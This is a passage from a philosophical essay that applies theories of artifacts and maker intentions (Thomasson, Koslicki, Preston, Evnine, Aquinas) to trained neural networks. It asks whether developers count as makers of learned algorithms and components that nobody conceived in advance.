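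Thomasson expects the concept that makers share to be highly incomplete, because artifacts of one kind can differ in many ways. Someone can decide to give a toaster curved sides without thinking that toasters must have them. On this account, a developer can likewise intend to make a language model without having a view about its inner workings, and she should count as having made one if it predicts well.

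How much such a concept leaves open depends partly on the size of the class. In the yards-to-feet network, the class contains "multiply by *w*" for every number *w*, and the developer's idea, "multiply by three", picks out one member. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained had so many weights that, even if each could take only ten values, the number of possible settings would have more than 200,000 digits. Very few of those settings would add correctly, but the five reported runs show that more than one does, and "adder" applies equally to every setting that does.

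The answer is different for the learned algorithm. Suppose a colleague asks the developer which algorithm she is making, and she replies, as in the whitzool example, that it is whichever one the network ends up with. She can judge whether the network's answers are right, but she has no standard that the Clock algorithm would meet and the Pizza algorithm would fail. In Thomasson's terms, she intentionally makes an adder, but she does not intentionally make a Clock, even if her adder uses that algorithm.

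Researchers could still be right to call the network a Clock. Thomasson points out that a term can apply to artifacts without implying that anybody intended it to apply. Every seven-inch aluminium cylinder may be an artifact, but an object could fit that description by accident. She also discusses things that depend on human minds but can exist without anybody having a concept of them. A recession depends on people's beliefs about money, but a country could be in one even if nobody had ever thought of recessions.

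Learned algorithms seem to be like this. A network that adds would not exist without its developers' intentions, but its algorithm can remain unknown to everyone. Researchers can also be wrong about the algorithm. In the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, at least one side must be wrong.

On this view, an engineer who sets an adder's weights by hand from published formulas has a substantive concept of its procedure, so she makes an artifact of that specific kind. Oddly, a trained network might have identical weights without belonging to that kind. The path worn into the grass raises the same difficulty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what would turn such a path into an artifact. The gardener might only have to notice it and approve, or she might have to maintain it by sweeping away the leaves.

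A developer who finds that her network uses circles and decides to keep it has noticed and approved. If she then trains it on further problems and adds a penalty for losing the circles, that is more like sweeping. She has the concept and works to make the network conform to it, so Thomasson might count her as a maker of the specific kind from then on, even though the circles first arose without any idea of hers.

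Thomasson does not require makers to shape objects themselves. People who design manufacturing machinery can be makers, and so can customers who order products under a quite specific description. A developer can therefore be a maker even though gradient descent sets the weights. But the designer of a bottle-making machine knows what a bottle is, and the customer has to describe the product specifically, so neither example shows that someone can be the maker of a procedure that nobody has described.

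### Bell's telephone and other difficulties

Koslicki thinks theories like Thomasson's give makers too much authority. Suppose Alexander Graham Bell intended the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, and later users came to treat it as a way of talking over long distances. (She borrows the example from Carrara and Vermaas, who suggest it is historically accurate.) If the maker's intention settles what a thing is, Bell's invention is a hearing aid, and so is every later device made as something of the same type.

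A defender could try to save the theory by describing Bell's intention more generally. Perhaps he meant only to build something that converts sound into electrical signals, and left open how people would use it. Koslicki replies that this misdescribes Bell if a more specific aim guided him.

Koslicki's reply counts against only some developers. She warns against pretending that an intention was general, whereas Aquinas's triangle argument concerns what follows when it really was. A developer who never thought about procedures can truthfully say that she intended any procedure that adds, but one who meant her network to carry digits, and finds that it uses circles instead, cannot.

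The more general intention that the defender attributes to Bell also differs from a developer's. It partly specifies how the device works but not what it is for, whereas a developer usually knows the purpose and does not specify how the device will work.

Koslicki considers two other repairs. One adds long-distance conversation to the function that Bell intended, but this would put modern hearing aids and telephones in a single kind. The other lets either makers or users determine an artifact's kind, but this leaves the kind undetermined when they disagree.

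By-products are also hard to classify. Carpenters leave sawdust, people doodle without meaning to draw anything, and a village can form as families build houses near one another without an overall plan. Author-intention theories do not count all of these results as artifacts, but the results do not obviously belong to natural kinds either. Koslicki regards their status as unsettled.

A trained network contains something like sawdust, a by-product of its making. Nanda and colleagues' adder did better when they kept only its main frequencies and discarded the noise. But the adder could not exist without its procedure for adding, whereas a table does not need the sawdust left over from making it. The procedure is more like the layout of the unplanned village, which people rely on to get around although nobody designed it. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody decides the value of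 each weight the way each family decided where to put its house.

Mass production is another of Koslicki's examples. A baker can make twelve biscuits with a single intention, and that intention does not distinguish one biscuit from another. Nanda and colleagues had much the same intention for all five of their networks, so it cannot explain why the networks' frequencies differed.

Koslicki's most far-reaching objection concerns amulets. Suppose someone invents the amulet to ward off evil spirits, and other people copy and wear amulets for the same reason, but there are no evil spirits. The inventor and the users agree about what an amulet can do, and they are all wrong. Koslicki suggests that an amulet might really be a piece of jewellery. She concludes that a theory of artifacts should give more weight to the capacities of the objects themselves.

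In a footnote, Koslicki mentions the Baghdad Battery, a set of ancient clay pots that archaeologists found in Iraq in 1936. The pots seem able to work as batteries, although people made them long before anyone had a scientific understanding of electricity. She leaves this controversial case undecided. If the pots are batteries, they belong to a kind that neither their makers nor their users had a concept of. A trained network could likewise belong to the kind "Clock" because of how it works. But this would be a fact about the form in the product, which Aquinas distinguishes from the exemplar that a product imitates.

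A theory based on capacities has to allow for things that do not work. Koslicki proposes to include capacities that an object could acquire, in the way that a faulty can-opener could open cans after a repair or a person who has never played the violin could learn to. An untrained network shows why this needs a limit. It could learn to add, but from the same starting weights it could learn to multiply instead. Before training, only its developers' plans make it a future adder, so their purpose seems to matter after all. Koslicki admits that separating an artifact's function from the many other things it could do is a challenge for her approach.

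### Use, copying and new kinds

Beth Preston, whose account Koslicki discusses at length, gives makers less authority than Thomasson does. Preston thinks that plans are always incomplete, so people improvise throughout their work. She rejects the common picture of production, which Aquinas's architect fits well, in which a designer works out a plan and somebody then carries it out faithfully. She also thinks that people get their purposes from a society that already makes and uses things, so someone intends to make a plate, for example, because she lives in a culture that has plates.

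Preston distinguishes a thing's system function from its proper function. Its system function is what it currently does as part of some larger arrangement. Its proper function is the effect for which people kept making things of its type, so it depends on history. The proper function of a plate is to hold food, but a plate under a potted plant has the system function of catching water.

Suppose someone invents the can-opener. If the first one works, it has a system function, and its copies acquire a proper function as people reproduce it because it works. If it does not work, Preston says it has no function, whatever its inventor hoped. Koslicki finds this uncomfortable because it leaves no basis for calling the object a can-opener, even a bad one.

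Preston's theory easily assigns functions to the parts of a working network. The frequencies in an adder help it pick out the right answer, so they have system functions as soon as training is over. If a company copies a successful language model onto thousands of computers, the model can acquire a proper function. Perhaps its parts can too, even if nobody knows they exist, since the company copies them along with the model.

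Preston also recognises phantom functions, which are functions that a thing has but could never perform. Racing cars once had tapered tails because of a false theory of drag, and people kept building them until they learned that the tails did not help. Preston takes a thing's proper function to be the effect that best explains why people keep using and reproducing it, even if it never has that effect. Training recipes could easily contain similar features. If developers keep a useless step because they believe it makes networks more accurate, improving accuracy would be its phantom function.

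Simon Evnine defends the authority of makers by allowing users to become makers. People engage in what he calls counter-use when they deliberately depart from the accepted way of using something. If the new practice becomes established, and changes what people generally know about the thing and find notable in it, the users may have created a new kind. For example, a community that took up a slur and used it without contempt would create a new word with the old spelling. On this view, Bell invented a hearing aid in the telephone case, and later users created a second kind of artifact with the same name.

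Suppose researchers train a model only to measure how predictable English is, and other people start using it as a writing assistant. Evnine could say that these users have created a new kind of artifact without changing the model's weights. They would be its makers, although they know even less about its algorithm than the researchers do. The algorithm already had its form when the users contributed a purpose and a practice.

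Koslicki points out that counter-use cannot settle the case of amulets, because users want the same thing from them as the inventor did. Evnine says that in this case a new kind can arise if enough people in the maker's society believe that the object works. This shared belief is also about what the object does, and it need not include any idea of how the object does it.

### Parts that nobody planned

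The purpose of a whole network is usually easier to state than the purposes of its parts. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), deep networks develop specialised roles that their designers often did not anticipate. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Clint Hurshman argues that the components of such networks have no functions that derive from anyone's intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper that disputes this conclusion, Hurshman's reason is that engineers lack the beliefs about component-level mechanisms that such functions would require.

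A carpenter can intend a hinge to carry a door because she knows the hinge is there and has a view about what it does. But nobody had a view about Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 until researchers found it.

Hurshman's reason is less convincing for parts that engineers design. Many image-recognition networks have small filters that slide across a picture and detect patterns in it. Engineers chose this arrangement and have beliefs about what it is good for. They do not normally choose which pattern each filter will detect, so they lack the relevant beliefs only about what the filters learn. Their beliefs therefore cover roughly the architecture but not the weights, as a partial exemplar would.

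One way to assign functions to the learned parts of a network is to look at their history. Suppose a kind of brain activity in ancestral frogs carried information about flies, and this helped those frogs reproduce. Many philosophers would say that the same activity in frogs today has the function of carrying that information. They call such functions etiological. Some extend the idea to networks, with training in place of natural selection, so that a feature has the function of doing whatever led training to select it.

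*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* looks to people instead, because networks are artifacts and not organisms. It proposes what it calls deployment functions and defines them in two steps:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F.

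A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions therefore has that function, even if its developers trained it to predict the next word. Its components can also have functions, even if nobody has any beliefs about them.

The paper's main example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Researchers have traced this durability to minerals that form plate-like structures, which resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it do so. The paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the structures.

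Deployment functions would suit interpretability research in several ways. If the last-digit feature stopped helping Claude 3.5 Haiku to add, researchers could say that it was malfunctioning, not just doing something different, because people use the model to get correct answers. They could also say that a component misrepresents something if its function is to carry information about that thing and it fails to do so. Researchers also usually want to explain how a component affects what people now use the model for, which may differ from what it did during training.

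The reply to Hurshman is plausible if the question is only whether a component has a function. A researcher who finds an unexpected component could say what it is for without claiming that anyone planned it. But the reply succeeds by dropping the requirement that makers have beliefs about the component, so it cannot show that they conceived its form. The Romans wanted durable concrete and had a recipe for it, but they were not copying a pattern of mineral plates. In Aristotle's terms, their knowledge of the plates' effect was closer to experience than to art.

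Deployment functions also cannot be exemplars, because an exemplar has to come before the product, and a feature can gain or lose a deployment function after the model is trained. Suppose a school uses a trained model as a tutor, and one of the model's features helps by detecting when a pupil is confused. A shipping company uses a copy of the same model to put addresses into a standard format, where the feature contributes nothing and so has no function. If the company later starts tutoring its staff, the feature will acquire a function there without any change to the model's weights.

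A maker who has conceived a design can also use it to identify missing parts. An architect can look at her drawing and see that the builders have left out a window. If developers had conceived a network's procedure, they could likewise discover that the trained network lacked one of its steps. From deployment functions, they could tell only that the network as a whole was failing, because a component has no deployment function until it contributes something.

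### A form in the mind or only a purpose

Current theories differ over how much of the product someone must have thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Karen Neander requires very little, since she thinks a designer can give a thing a function just by believing or hoping that it will have the desired effect.

Lynne Rudder Baker requires more of makers. To make a stop sign, someone must understand what stop signs are for, know how to construct one, intend to construct one and be reasonably successful. If a cosmic ray struck a sheet of scrap metal and turned it red with the right white letters, the result would not be a stop sign. Developers can meet Baker's conditions for making a translator if knowing how to train one counts as knowing how to construct one.

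Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas think that a designer establishes an artifact's function by working out a plan for its use. The designer must also be able to justify the claim that the plan will succeed, which requires knowing what the artifact's physical capacities do. This test is harder for developers to pass, because good results on new examples show only that the network works, just as the shopper's check shows only that her watch works.

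*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) adapts the work of the philosopher of technology Peter Kroes to AI. It describes an AI system by its functional characteristics, which are its goals and tasks, and its structural characteristics, which include data sets, algorithms, hardware and the procedures practitioners follow to coordinate the components. The learned model is one of these components, so it is part of an artifact. But a component can be part of an artifact even if nobody designed its inner structure, as with the minerals in Roman concrete.

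The following table compares what the main theories require of a mind and how each applies to a learned algorithm that nobody conceived beforehand.

| Account | What somebody must have in mind | Result for the unconceived algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | A form that the product is to imitate | It has no exemplar in the developers' minds |
| Thomasson | A substantive concept of the kind, which may concern only what the thing does | It belongs to an intended adder but is not itself an intended kind |
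| Evnine | A maker's or counter-user's intention | New uses can change the network's kind, but they do not supply the algorithm's form |
| Preston | No plan for the particular thing | Its parts have functions if they do something useful |
| Koslicki | Nothing that settles the kind by itself | The network's own capacities may determine its kind |
| Deployment functions | A purpose for the whole system | Its parts have functions if they serve that purpose |

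Thomasson and Aquinas agree that the maker's idea sets a standard for the product, but differ over what the idea must include. Thomasson lets the first makers of a kind decide which features matter. If they define an adder by its answers, a developer who knows what answers to expect has an adequate concept of an adder. For Aquinas, the same developer may have little more than an end in mind. Thomasson's theory therefore makes the generic answer easier to accept, but only because it lets a use fill the role that Aquinas gives to a form.

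The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel would doubt that developers are unusual in this respect. He writes that building an artifact requires "black boxes all the way down", because every maker relies on processes that she did not design and does not understand. A carpenter, for example, can glue a joint without knowing any chemistry.

A follower of Aquinas can accept this about the glue, since he thinks that nature supplies the craftsman's materials. But the carpenter understands how the joints hold the table together, whereas the developers of an adder may not understand how its parts add. Thomasson could answer that the adder's procedure for adding is like the glue, because one can have the concept of an adder without knowing the procedure. They would then disagree about whether something is an adder because of the answers it gives or because of how its parts produce them.
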